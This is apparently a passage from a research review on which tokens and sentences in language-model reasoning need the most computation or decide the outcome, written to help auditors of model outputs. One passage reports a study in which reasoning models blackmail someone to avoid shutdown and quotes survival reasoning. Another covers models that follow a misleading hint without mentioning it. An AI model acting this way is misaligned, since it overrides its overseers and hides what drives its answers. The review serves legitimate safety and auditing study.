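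A later token can be decodable even if the model did no extra work to prepare it. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) distinguishes "pre-caching", in which the model computes something specifically because later tokens will need it, from "breadcrumbs", in which computation for the current token also happens to help later ones. Only pre-caching would add computation at the first token of a name. To separate the two, the researchers trained models with no reward for helping later predictions. They concluded that models the size of GPT-2 do little pre-caching and that larger models do more. Since Gupta and colleagues find late first tokens even in GPT2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2, pre-caching is probably not the main cause in that model.

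A three-token name is short enough for a model to anticipate. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models trained on an artificial grammar planned mainly for the next few tokens. But when finding a path through a network, the models' earlier computation contained more information about the second intermediate stop than about the first, so how far ahead a model plans seems to depend on the task.

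Research on how models read split words helps explain why later tokens need little computation. Before predicting "City", a model has to combine "New" and "York" into one place. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, split ordinary words artificially, for example "poor" into "po" and "or", and copied internal activations between runs to find where the model reassembles them. Attention carries a signal from the earlier pieces to the last one, and the feed-forward part combines that signal with the last piece. In all twelve models tested, this happened mostly in the first 6 to 30 per cent of the layers, or by about layer 10 in a 32-layer model. A third token that emerges around layer 12 would fit this timing.

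Reassembly sometimes fails. When Busigin and Pinter split "advanced" into "advance" and "d", Llama2-7B continued as if the "d" began a new word, with predictions such as "raft". But their experiments tested how the model processes words it has already been given, not how it chooses the next one. They also left out words that have no single-token form, which include many names. There is reasonable support for the idea that a word's later tokens need little computation because the first one narrows the choice. It is plausible that anticipation makes the first token need more computation in larger models, but this has little direct support.

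### Rare words, results and answer symbols

Rare words also seem to need more computation by a measure that does not use a lens. Kervadec and colleagues had five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters continue 660 short prompts from fiction, news and Wikipedia. They estimated the computation density of each generated word, then trained a statistical model to predict it from the word's frequency and position. In all five language models, rarer words had higher predicted density.

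The scoring method may exaggerate this effect, because each word received the highest density among its tokens. Rare words usually have more tokens, and the highest of several values tends to be larger than a single value, even if no token is unusual.

The results for position are less consistent. In three models, density fell as the text grew longer, and in the other two it stayed roughly flat. In all five, density was higher for the first few words after the prompt. Kervadec and colleagues speculate that models need more computation to process a prompt written by a person than to process their own output. Since each continuation was only 30 tokens long, the experiment cannot show whether the early part of a long reasoning trace also needs more computation.

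Chen and colleagues show how early or late each token settled in one answer by GPT-OSS-120B to a science question. Words such as "and" and "is" settled early. The tokens after "+" and "=" settled late, as did the answer "13" and the option label "(D)". When the model repeated "13", the token settled earlier than it had the first time. This would be expected if the model had to calculate the first "13" but only copy the later ones, though it is a single example.

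Gupta and colleagues found broader evidence for answer symbols by testing models on multiple-choice questions and on classification tasks such as labelling a review "positive" or "negative". The valid options rose to the top of the ranking in the first half of the layers, and the models used the remaining layers to choose among them. On the review task, Pythia's top prediction was on average "positive" until the last layer, whatever the final answer.

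One experiment tested this without the lens by copying the hidden state from a review question into the same layer while the model was answering a multiple-choice question. When the state was copied in an early layer, the model still answered A, B, C or D, but when it was copied in a later layer, the model answered "positive" or "negative". So by the later layers, the state determines which set of options the answer comes from. The experiment doesn't measure how many layers the model needs to choose the right option from that set.

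### What a trained router allocates

A lens only estimates what a model could have predicted with fewer layers. Luo, Wang and Yan (2025), in *Adaptive Layer-skipping in Pre-trained LLMs*, built a system called FlexiDepth that actually skips layers. They left the original parameters of Llama-3-8B-Instruct unchanged and added a small router to each of its last 16 layers. For each token, the router either runs the full layer or replaces most of it with a much smaller network. Training minimises

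prediction loss + α × average of (layers used)²

where the number of layers used is a soft count based on the routers' scores, and α sets how heavily the system penalises computation. The routers therefore learn to run a layer where skipping it would make predictions worse. Versions that skipped about 8 of the 32 layers matched the original model's average performance on six benchmarks.

Luo and colleagues recorded the layers used in 100 generated texts for each of six tasks. Du and colleagues later compared these records with their own measure, sufficient compute. The last column gives the rank correlation between the two for the Qwen models, after controlling for position and word length.

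| Task | Average layers used, of 32 | Correlation with sufficient compute |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a list of numbers | 20.1 | 0.13 |
| Copying a paragraph | 22.0 | 0.06 |
| Adding a list of numbers | 22.5 | 0.29 |
| Multiplying a list of numbers | 23.9 | 0.41 |
| Summarising a paragraph | 28.7 | 0.28 |
| Continuing a paragraph | 30.3 | 0.28 |

Copying takes fewer layers than composing new text, and repeating numbers takes fewer than calculating with them. In the calculations, tokens to the right of an equals sign used more layers than those to the left. This result agrees with Chen and colleagues' example and comes from a model that actually skipped layers.

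Surprisingly, continuing a paragraph uses more layers than multiplying up to ten two-digit numbers. One reason may be that the multiplication texts also contain many copied numbers, which lower the average. Another may be uncertainty, since a paragraph can continue in many ways. Luo and colleagues say that tokens involving either calculation or high uncertainty use more layers, but their averages do not separate the two.

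The number of layers used also does not show how many the model would have needed to answer correctly. Du and colleagues found 68 correct answers among the additions and describe the multiplications as incorrect. The allocation depends on the training settings too. Halving α reduced the average number of skipped layers across the benchmarks from about 6 to 3. A simpler router gave too few layers to tokens in hard calculations, which reduced accuracy on school mathematics problems from 66 to 13 per cent.

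### How little surface features explain

Du and colleagues found that simple features of a word are weak predictors of its sufficient compute, despite the patterns described so far. Whether a word contains digits or operators, its length, its frequency and its position together explained only 2.5 per cent of the variance in one regression and 3.2 per cent in another. Longer words needed slightly more compute, but words with digits and spans of operators or punctuation needed slightly less.

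The result for digits does not necessarily contradict the evidence from calculations. In "12 × 17 = 204", the model may have copied 12 and 17 from the question, and only 204 requires arithmetic. A feature that marks all three as numbers groups tokens that need little computation with one that needs a lot. Similarly, an equals sign may be easy to predict even if the token after it is hard.

A rule that explains little of the variance can also be useful when few words need heavy computation. Suppose 8 per cent of words need it, and a rule flags 10 per cent of all words, of which 22 per cent need it. Among unflagged words, the share is 6.4 per cent. A flagged word is then more than three times as likely to need heavy computation as an unflagged one, yet the rule explains only 3 per cent of the variance. An auditor who followed the rule would read a tenth of the text and find just over a quarter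 of the words that need heavy computation, which is better than chance but leaves most of them unread.

The low figures are probably not just measurement noise. Du and colleagues compared word rankings from three model families, controlling for surprisal and position, and found correlations of 0.32 to 0.48. Also controlling for word length and frequency barely changed the agreement between the two families for which they report this test. The same words therefore tend to be hard for different models, mostly because of their context rather than their appearance.

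These regressions don't test the pattern in names. They assign each word the highest value among its tokens, which hides any difference between a word's first token and the rest. They also have no feature that marks where a multi-word name begins.

### Checking the first token of each name

If an auditor checking a model-written biography has time to inspect only one token per name, Gupta and colleagues' results give a reason to choose the first, provided the model recalled the name from memory. The first token usually takes the most depth, and the later ones mostly complete a choice already made. But the first token does not always identify the entity. "New" could begin New York or New Delhi, and "George" could begin the names of several American presidents. In such cases the auditor should inspect the token where the possible names diverge.

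The same results show where correct recall takes many layers. They give no reason to think that a first token is especially likely to be wrong, and the appendix on wrong answers suggests that depth behaves differently when the answer is wrong. A later section takes up the separate question of whether uncertainty estimates detect invented names best at the first token. The results also cannot establish that names need more computation than calculations, because the measurements come from different models and different lenses.

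The rule is weakest for names the model copies. FlexiDepth used few layers for copying, and in Chen and colleagues' example, the repeated "13" settled earlier than the first one. If a model gets a name wrong in its first paragraph and repeats it ten times, the repetitions will probably take little computation, even though they are just as wrong.

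## Tokens where a different choice changes the outcome

How much computation a token needs does not show how much it influenced the outcome. Researchers measure influence by resampling, or use entropy as a substitute that requires less computation.

### How resampling works

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, start from one finished text, the base path. At each position they keep everything before it, put in one of the tokens the model might have written there, and let the model finish the text many times. They record how each continuation ends, for example which answer it gives, and then do the same for the other likely tokens at that position. In its simplest form, the outcome distribution at position t is

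oₜ = Σ p(w) · oₜ,w

where p(w) is the probability of token w at that position, and oₜ,w gives the share of continuations beginning with w that reach each outcome. A sudden change in oₜ from one position to the next suggests a forking token.

Suppose a word problem says that Anna sold 10 goats on Monday and twice as many on Tuesday. The model has written "On Tuesday she sold", and gives "twice" a probability of 0.7 and "two" (as in "two more") 0.3. The researchers generate 30 continuations from each. The correct answer is reached by 24 of those beginning with "twice" and 3 of those beginning with "two". The estimated chance of a correct answer is therefore 0.59 before the model chooses between the two words (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1), and 0.8 after it writes "twice".

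Is a rise from 0.59 to 0.8 real? Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, give the sampling variance of such an estimate as

variance = Σ p(w)² · q(w)(1 − q(w)) / S

where q(w) is the share of continuations from w with the outcome in question, and S is the number of continuations per token. For the first estimate this gives a standard error of 0.05. For the second it is 0.07, if the token after "twice" is nearly certain. The rise of 0.21 is then about 2.3 times its own standard error. That would be fairly convincing for a single comparison, but in a text of 200 tokens, chance alone would produce about four changes of that relative size. With 200 continuations per token instead of 30, the same rise would be six standard errors.

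The formula for oₜ also limits how far a likely token can move the outcome. If the model writes a token that had a probability of 0.98, the chance of any outcome can change by at most 0.02, because 98% of the earlier estimate already came from continuations with that token. A different token might still lead to a very different outcome. In the earlier example, "delete" also had a probability of 0.98, so the loss of the files was already close to certain one token before, and an auditor who looks for sudden changes in oₜ would miss "delete". Comparing oₜ,w for "delete" and "archive" would reveal the token's influence, but the auditor would have to test a word with a probability of 0.02 or less, and Bigelow and colleagues test alternatives only down to 0.05.

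### Expected and unexpected forks

Bigelow and colleagues applied their method to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on seven tasks with 30 questions each. They took the model's most probable text as the base path, generated 30 continuations from each likely token, and had a second model extract the final answers. This took about a million tokens per base path.

To find sudden changes, they measured how far each outcome distribution was from the one at the start of the text. They fitted a statistical model that divides this series of distances into straight segments and estimates the probability of a break at each token. They counted a text as having a change point if at least one break was nine times as probable as none. On the four mathematics and question-answering tasks, 27 to 43 per cent of texts had one. The share was 63 per cent when the language model had to join the last letters of four names, 7 per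 cent for short stories and zero for a simple puzzle about flipping coins.

Some decisive tokens are the ones a reader would expect. One question depended on identifying an American actress born on 19 June 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common outcome until the model wrote "Mia", the first token of "Mia Sara". After that, almost every continuation ended with Mia Sara, so checking the first token of the name would have found the error.

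In a physics question, the decisive token was a digit in the answer. The model gave "9" a probability of 54 per cent and "8" 29 per cent, and wrote 9.8 m/s², although the equation it had just written comes to 8.9. In the last-letter task, too, the outcome often stayed open until the model spelled out its answer. These tokens do change the outcome, but they are in the answer, so an auditor who reads it has already found them.

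Other forks are harder to explain. In a word problem about electricity use, the model's most common answer was $3,528 when it followed "weekly consumption" with an opening parenthesis, and $504 when it continued with "by". The solution didn't need anything in the parenthesis, so an auditor choosing tokens by their meaning would have no reason to look there.

With only thirty continuations, some of these changes may be noise. In a 2026 follow-up, Bigelow and colleagues tested two models with 8 billion parameters on 100 multiple-choice questions. They used 200 continuations per token for one model and 200 per sentence for the other, and 1,000 per token for two questions. With these larger samples, most of the small fluctuations disappeared, and the outcome distribution stayed flat or drifted slowly, apart from a few sharp changes. The remaining noise shrank in proportion to 1/√S, as the formula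 predicts, so halving it takes four times as many continuations.

Outcomes change little between forks, so neighbouring positions can share their samples. The follow-up first locates the likely forks and then averages the counts between them. This cuts the computation to about a quarter and locates forks just as accurately, although averaging gave slightly worse estimates than the raw counts for the largest forks. Resampling only every sixteenth token takes even less computation but misses most of the forks. The tests used short texts with fixed answer options, and nobody knows yet whether outcomes change as little between forks in long reasoning traces.

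A second analysis in the 2024 work estimates the probability that a text reaches its end without the model drawing a token that would greatly change the outcome. The averages for the seven tasks are only 0.13 to 0.33. Even rare forks can produce averages this low, since thirty positions with a 5 per cent risk each leave a 0.21 chance of avoiding every fork. But the average for the coin puzzle is 0.20, although the model's answer there was practically certain from the start. It would not have been certain if many likely tokens led to another answer. Noise may therefore have inflated the estimated risk, and these averages are weaker evidence than the individual forks.

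Bigelow and colleagues also find almost no correlation between a token's probability and the probability of a change point there. Many of the clearest change points fall on tokens to which the model gave high probability. But if a near-certain token barely moves the outcome distribution, the change can't really happen at those tokens. The detector may be marking a position next to the token that caused the change, or reacting to noise. In either case, the weak correlation is poor evidence that forks occur regardless of uncertainty.

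Auditors may eventually be able to find forks without resampling. Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, trained probes to predict a small Llama model's outcome distribution from its hidden states. In one of their examples, the token "loss" moved the model from the correct answer, a 3 per cent profit, to a 3 per cent loss. The probes' average error (Kullback–Leibler divergence) was 0.11, compared with 0.19 for probes that used another model's hidden states on the same text. So the model's hidden states seem to contain some information about likely outcomes that is not in the text. But the study used only ten texts, and the test positions appear to come from the same texts as the training positions. Neighbouring positions have similar outcomes, so this test is easy, and the probes might do much worse on a new text.

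### High-entropy tokens in reasoning and training

The best-known evidence that a minority of tokens decides the outcome comes from Wang and colleagues, who select tokens by entropy, a measure of uncertainty. They had Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, write more than a million tokens on competition mathematics. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and only a fifth were above 0.672. Average entropy was lowest for word endings, pieces of code and parts of mathematical expressions, and highest for words that connect steps or introduce assumptions.

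Wang and colleagues tested whether the high-entropy tokens matter by giving them a different temperature from the rest. Lowering the temperature at high-entropy tokens reduced accuracy much more than lowering it at other tokens. Raising it at the other tokens could make the model write nonsense, and gave much worse results than raising it at the high-entropy ones.

The result of the first comparison follows partly from how temperature works. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.99 and a single alternative 0.01, halving the temperature raises the 0.99 to 0.9999, which hardly changes what the model writes. Doubling the temperature raises the alternative's probability from 0.01 to 0.09. A long trace contains thousands of such positions, so the model would soon write many tokens it would normally avoid. This ruins the text, which suggests that low-entropy tokens also affect the outcome.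 They rarely cause variation because the model almost always chooses the same token at those positions.

The larger experiment used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many solutions, a program checks the final answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make the successful solutions more likely. Wang and colleagues restricted these adjustments to the 20 per cent of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. The table gives percentage accuracy after ordinary and restricted training. The last column averages six mathematics benchmarks, including the two AIME competitions.

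| Model trained | AIME 2024, all tokens → top 20% | AIME 2025, all tokens → top 20% | Average, all tokens → top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 55.8 → 63.5 | 45.6 → 56.7 | 66.6 → 70.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.2 → 50.4 | 38.1 → 42.9 | 61.4 → 64.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3 → 34.6 | 25.4 → 26.3 | 53.7 → 54.2 |

Training on only the other 80 per cent of tokens gave much worse results. The restricted method also did better with a Llama model, but Wang and colleagues consider that result less convincing because both versions of the model scored very low on AIME 2024.

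These results show that high-entropy tokens are a good place to adjust a model. They are much weaker evidence that an auditor should read those tokens and skip the others. Where a model nearly always writes the same token, training has little variation to learn from. The adjustments are also small there, because the change to a written token's logit is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. This factor is 0.5 at p = 0.5 but only 0.001 at p = 0.999. A confident mistake therefore contributes very little to training, however much it damages the answer, yet it is among the mistakes an auditor most needs to find.

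The gains are also averages over many thousands of solutions, so they do not show that any particular high-entropy token changed the answer. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that less than 10 per cent of high-entropy tokens serve planning, and much of the rest may be variation in phrasing.

Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, separate phrasing from content by dividing the vocabulary into two groups. One contains connectives such as "so" and "wait" together with formatting, and the other contains everything else. Entropy then splits exactly into three parts:

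H = H(s) + s · H(connectives) + (1 − s) · H(content)

The total probability of the first group is s, and H(s) is the entropy of the choice between the two groups. The other two terms measure the uncertainty within each group. Suppose a model gives "So" and "Therefore" a probability of 0.25 each and "204" a probability of 0.5. The three terms are 0.69, 0.35 and 0, so the entropy is 1.04 nats even though none of the uncertainty is about the content.

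Papamichalis and Ruane classify 26 to 41 per cent of the highest-entropy fifth of tokens as connectives or formatting in models trained on mathematics or on the output of stronger reasoning models. Some of these tokens may still matter, because a connective can affect what comes next. In one reasoning model, they measured 0.81 nats of shared information between the connective and the first content token after it. For comparison, a connective that determined which of two equally likely words came next would share 0.69 nats with that word. But the measurement covers only the next content token, and different choices there may still lead to the same answer.

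Training also affects which words have this role. In *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, Pang, Cao and Luo (2025) trained a model to decide whether two numbers in financial documents refer to the same fact. With reinforcement learning alone, the model's forking tokens tended to be general connectives such as "but" and "because". They related more closely to the task when the model was first trained on reasoning written by people. A fixed list of suspicious words would therefore suit some models better than others.

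### Critical tokens in wrong answers

An auditor may care more about where an answer went wrong than about forks in general. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Tokens Matter*, look for this point in incorrect solutions by generating 64 continuations after each token. The critical token is the first one after which no continuation reaches the correct answer, provided that fewer than 5 per cent do so after any later token. In one example, the model wrote that someone "owed" money, and every continuation failed. Writing "paid" instead made a correct answer much more likely.

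All 100 incorrect solutions to competition problems contained a critical token, as did 99 of 100 incorrect solutions to school word problems. Such high rates are expected, because every incorrect solution must eventually reach one. Once the model has stated a wrong final answer, no continuation can be correct unless the model retracts it.

Lin and colleagues compared the locations of the critical tokens with those of the tokens that human annotators had marked as errors. The locations differed in 65 per cent of the school problems and 87 per cent of the competition problems.

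| | Critical token before the error | At the error | After the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| School problems | 33 | 35 | 32 |
| Competition problems | 56 | 13 | 31 |

When the critical token comes after the error, the model could still have recovered for a while after making the mistake. When the critical token comes before the error, the model has presumably chosen an approach it cannot carry out correctly, but it has not yet written anything false. An auditor who inspects only the critical token will therefore often find nothing wrong, and would do better to read the text before and after it as well.

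Critical tokens also differ from the connectives at the top of Wang and colleagues' entropy ranking. Numbers and operators make up 45 of the 100 critical tokens in school problems and 56 of the 100 in competition problems, while function words make up only 18 and 23. The comparison is rough because the models and texts differ, but it suggests that an auditor reading only connectives would miss many critical tokens.

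Lin and colleagues then forbade the critical token and let the model choose another. About 30 per cent of the new continuations were correct, and at least one of 64 continuations was correct for more than 90 per cent of the problems. They had chosen tokens from which every continuation had failed, so some improvement was guaranteed, and a comparison with other tokens is useful. *Finding the Cracks* (2026) identifies critical tokens by a different method and reports that replacing them improved accuracy significantly more than replacing random tokens did.

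In *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) define a critical token differently. A mistake on it must almost always make the final answer wrong, and the model must be much less certain about it than about the rest of the text. They trained a small GPT-2 model to add numbers step by step in a fixed format, then tested it on numbers one or two digits longer than any it had seen. The model tended to treat these as shorter numbers, and whenever it got one of the tokens for the extra digits wrong, the sum was wrong too.

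In this task, the influential tokens and the uncertain ones were the same. Vassoyan and colleagues used this to improve training. Reinforcement learning usually penalizes departures from the original model, and they weakened this penalty where the original model was uncertain. The model then learned eight-digit addition considerably better than with the usual penalty. But since their definition of influential tokens requires uncertainty, the result cannot show that influential tokens are generally uncertain. They also note that the method does not deal with overconfidence. Unlike an ordinary reasoning trace, the fixed format gave the model little opportunity to notice and correct a mistake.

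### The influence of whole sentences

Single tokens may be too small a unit for long reasoning traces, where a model can express one idea in many ways. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, resample whole sentences instead. For each sentence S, they generate 100 continuations that keep it and 100 that start just before it, so that the model writes a new sentence T in its place. They then discard the cases in which T means much the same as S, and compare the final answers:

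importance(S) = KL( answers with a different sentence T ‖ answers with S )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If 80 per cent of the answers are correct with S and 40 per cent with a different sentence, and all the incorrect answers are the same, the importance is 0.4 ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.2), or 0.38 nats. Discarding similar sentences matters because replacing "So we get" with "Therefore we get" does not test whether the step was necessary.

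They applied this to twenty traces from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, on ten mathematics problems that the model solved 25 to 75 per cent of the time. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had more influence than those that recalled facts or did calculations.

In one problem, the model must find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplies five base-16 digits by four binary digits each and gets 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits. The chance of a correct answer falls steadily until the thirteenth sentence, where the model chooses to convert the number to decimal first, and then rises sharply. The long calculation that follows probably takes much of the computation, but the model usually reaches the right result once it has chosen this method.

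Stopping the model after each sentence and forcing it to answer takes less compute than resampling. Bogdan and colleagues also tried this, and calculations then appeared most important. In the base-16 problem, the forced answers did not reveal the importance of the thirteenth sentence, because the model had chosen the right method but not yet carried it out. Resampling can detect the effect of such a choice because it lets the model continue, showing where its reasoning is likely to lead.

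Resampling sentences still takes a lot of compute. Generating 100 continuations from every sentence of an average trace, which has 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, takes about 30 million tokens. Two measures based on the model's attention take less compute, but their correlations with the effects that resampling measured on later sentences averaged only about 0.2. The sample is also small, and Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that the model answered inconsistently. On a problem that the model nearly always gets wrong, most sentences would have little measured influence, because the alternatives also lead to wrong answers.

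### Temperature and later recovery

All these measurements depend on how the model samples its tokens and on what it does afterwards, so influence may not be a property of the token at all. In the goat example, a temperature of 0.5 would raise the probability of "twice" from 0.7 to 0.84. Even if the continuations after each word stayed the same, the chance of a correct answer before that word would rise from 0.59 to 0.69, so writing "twice" would raise that chance by less. At a temperature of zero, the model would always write "twice", so there would be no fork in practice.

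Influence is best understood as a property of a token in a particular text, written by a particular model with particular settings. An auditor can account for this by resampling with the settings the model used, but it makes published results harder to compare. The 2026 follow-up by Bigelow and colleagues used a temperature of 1, while Bogdan and colleagues used 0.6 and excluded the least likely tokens. The difference between the outcomes after "twice" and after "two" is probably the more stable quantity, because it does not depend on how often the model chooses each word. Temperature still affects the continuations, however.

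Resampling already partly accounts for recovery, because each continuation runs to the end. Ideas that the model repeats are harder to assess. If an auditor removes a sentence and the model writes the same thing two sentences later, the answer will not change, and the sentence will seem unimportant even if the idea was essential.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) measured a sentence's influence by removing it, then removing the same idea each time it returned later in the reasoning. They counted the removals this took and measured influence only in continuations where the idea never came back. They tested four reasoning models in a fictional scenario where the model can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. When they removed each sentence only once, all types of sentence seemed about equally important. With the stricter method, sentences that planned the blackmail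 had more influence than the others. Statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after one to four removals and had almost no effect on the decision. An auditor searching for such statements would have found striking sentences that did little to cause the behaviour.

The result for planning sentences is partly a consequence of the method. A model that never writes anything resembling a plan for blackmail is unlikely to commit blackmail, so keeping only continuations without such a plan selects for harmless outcomes. The finding about survival statements is more informative, since a model could easily leave them out and still commit blackmail.

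Replacement text also has to be something the model might have written. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns into the reasoning. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other traces mostly had small effects on the final decision, and the model often ignored them. Sentences the model had generated at that point had larger effects, in some cases eliminating the blackmail entirely. A handwritten edit that doesn't change the decision is therefore weak evidence that the position is unimportant.

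Sometimes no single sentence is decisive. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. They selected 40 traces in which the model gave the suggested answer without mentioning the hint. They removed the hint from the question, kept the first few sentences of the trace, and let the model continue. The model usually gave the suggested answer gradually more often as they kept more of the trace. The hint seems to have influenced many small decisions, including whether to reconsider, since the model wrote "Wait" 30 per cent less often when it had seen a hint. An auditor who looked only for sudden changes in the outcome would miss most of this influence, even after resampling every sentence.

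## When a reasoning model settles on its answer

Resampling shows how a text could still have ended. A forced answer is quicker to get and shows what the model would answer if it had to stop reasoning at once. To get one, researchers cut the reasoning trace after a sentence, add the marker that ends the reasoning and the opening words of an answer, and record what the model writes next. Repeating this after every sentence shows how the model's answer and its confidence in it change over the trace.

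Forced answers measure uncertainty about the final answer, not entropy at the next token. A model may be almost certain that the answer is 204 while "So" and "Therefore" are equally likely as its next word. They also don't measure how much computation a token needs, and they are an imperfect guide to influence, as the base-16 problem showed. Forced answers show when an answer becomes available, which can be long after the choice that led to it.

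### The commitment boundary

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, applied this test to three reasoning models, using competition mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions. After each sentence they forced an answer and took the probability of its first token as the model's confidence. The commitment boundary is the sentence after which confidence rises most:

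i* = the sentence i with the largest pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

Here pᵢ is the confidence after sentence i. Suppose it is 0.20 with no reasoning, then 0.25, 0.22, 0.30, 0.92 and 0.95 after the first five sentences. The boundary is the fourth sentence, where confidence rises by 0.62, almost eight times the next largest rise of 0.08.

In 3,119 traces by gpt-oss-20b on the MATH-500 problems, the largest rise was a median of 4.6 times the second-largest. The boundary's position depended heavily on the model. Depending on the dataset, it came after 13 to 23 per cent of the reasoning in gemma-4-26B-A4B and after 43 to 68 per cent in gpt-oss-20b.

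Before the boundary, gpt-oss-20b often gave a different forced answer with fairly high confidence (0.69 on average) and later abandoned it. Traces with such provisional answers averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for the others. Separate traces on the same problem tended to share provisional answers, which suggests these were natural mistakes for that problem and not random noise.

After the boundary, confidence stayed above the midpoint between its starting and final levels in every trace. Yet the models began sentences with words such as "wait", "but" and "check" about as often as before. Scalena and colleagues call the reasoning after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning it has little or no effect on the final answer.

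### Is the reasoning after the boundary redundant?

Any series of confidence values has a largest rise, so every trace has a boundary by definition. Scalena and colleagues dropped traces in which the model was already correct without reasoning, and those in which reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. Confidence therefore rose substantially in every remaining trace, but the rise could have been gradual. Twenty sentences that each added 0.03 would also have passed the filter. The ratio of 4.6 is therefore good evidence that confidence usually jumps, at least for this model on these problems.

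The filter's bias towards traces that end correctly is a bigger problem for an auditor, because the results give little information about where a model settles on a wrong answer. A further filter removed traces in which a provisional answer began with the same token as the final one, because the first token's probability does not distinguish such answers. It removed about 9 per cent of traces overall, but 57 per cent of the Gemma model's traces on AIME 2025, leaving about 39 of 90.

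The boundary may sometimes just be the sentence that first contains the answer. After "so 12 × 17 = 204", a model forced to answer only has to copy the number. In that case, the jump in confidence marks the end of a calculation whose result the earlier sentences already determined.

Scalena and colleagues also tested influence more directly, by shifting a share of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's AIME 2025 traces up or down by 1 to 5 and then forcing the model to answer. In the "before" condition, they cut the trace off at the boundary and corrupted numbers in the part before it. In the "after" condition, they kept the whole trace and corrupted only numbers after the boundary. The table shows how often the model still gave its original answer.

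| Share of numbers corrupted | Before the boundary | After the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The two conditions differ in more than the location of the errors. In the "after" condition, the model still has the intact reasoning up to the boundary, which may include the answer itself. In the "before" condition, it has no intact reasoning, because the cut also removed the later text, where the errors might have been found and corrected. Such corrections are possible, since in about a third of the incorrect solutions that Lin and colleagues examined, a correct answer was still reachable after the token that human annotators had marked as the error. A better test would corrupt the early numbers and let the model continue reasoning.

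The "after" condition also shows that the later text can affect the answer. When half the numbers in that text were wrong, the answer changed in 28 per cent of runs, so the model was still using it. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that the text up to the boundary is enough to produce the answer and that the answer depends heavily on it.

### Detecting the boundary with a probe

Finding the boundary with forced answers requires running the model again after every sentence. Scalena and colleagues therefore trained a probe that uses the model's hidden states to classify each sentence as belonging to a stage with no answer, a provisional answer or the final answer. The probe fires when it predicts the final-answer stage. These are the results on MATH-500 traces held out from training.

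| Model | Detected | Fired too early | Never fired | Fired exactly at the boundary | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 92% | 6% | 0% | 27% | 9% |
| gemma-4-26B-A4B | 62% | 16% | 25% | 15% | 30% |
| Qwen3-14B | 98% | 2% | 0% | 4% | 19% |

The detection rates look better than they are. Scalena and colleagues define detection as firing within two sentences after the boundary, and they measure delay as a share of the trace. Two sentences would make up 19 per cent of a trace only if it had about ten sentences. The rates for detected, early and missing signals also add up to roughly 100 per cent for each model. "Detected" therefore probably means that the probe fired at any point from the boundary onwards.

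A delayed signal is still useful for saving computation. On MATH-500, stopping gpt-oss-20b at the probe's first signal kept 89 per cent of its accuracy and saved 39 per cent of the reasoning tokens. Waiting for five signals in a row kept 98 per cent of the accuracy and saved 26 per cent of the tokens. An auditor who wants to read the sentence where the answer settled needs more precision, because with Qwen3-14B the probe would typically point about a fifth of the trace too late.

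### Easy and hard questions

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared what a model's internal states reveal about its answer with what its text reveals. They tested DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-120B on two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps to answer.

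At each point in a trace, Boppana and colleagues tried to predict the model's final choice using a probe, a forced answer, and a second language model that read the text so far. This text monitor could also reply that the text did not yet indicate an answer. The researchers call reasoning performative when the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out. *Reasoning Theater*, a summary from Goodfire, where most of them work, stresses that the term does not imply deception.

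On one history question, the probe gave the final choice a probability above 90 per cent before the reasoning began. DeepSeek-R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. On a question about Python, the probability of one option also rose to 90 per cent, but the model then wrote that the question concerned Python 3 and switched to another option. Stopping the model at 90 per cent would have changed its answer.

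To measure performativity across many questions, Boppana and colleagues compared how quickly the probe and the text monitor became more accurate over the trace. If the probe's accuracy rises from 0.8 to 1 and the monitor's from 0.4 to 1, the difference in slope is 0.4. The actual values were:

| Model | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

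Both models had lower values on the harder questions, but the drop was much smaller for GPT-OSS-120B. A value near zero also doesn't mean that the text revealed the answer as early as the internal states did. If the probe's accuracy rises from 0.5 to 0.9 while the monitor's rises from 0.3 to 0.7, the difference in slope is zero even though the probe is more accurate throughout. Goodfire's results on early stopping suggest that some of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on GPQA-Diamond was unnecessary too. Stopping once the probe's confidence reached 95 per cent, and taking its prediction as the answer, saved 33 per cent of the tokens with no loss of accuracy. On MMLU-Redux it saved 68 per cent and kept 97 per cent of the accuracy.

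The gap on easy questions is partly due to the monitor's instructions, which discouraged it from using its own knowledge of the subject, whereas the probe can draw on the model's knowledge even before the model has written anything. A large gap shows that the text had not yet indicated an answer, but an outside observer might still have guessed it from the question.

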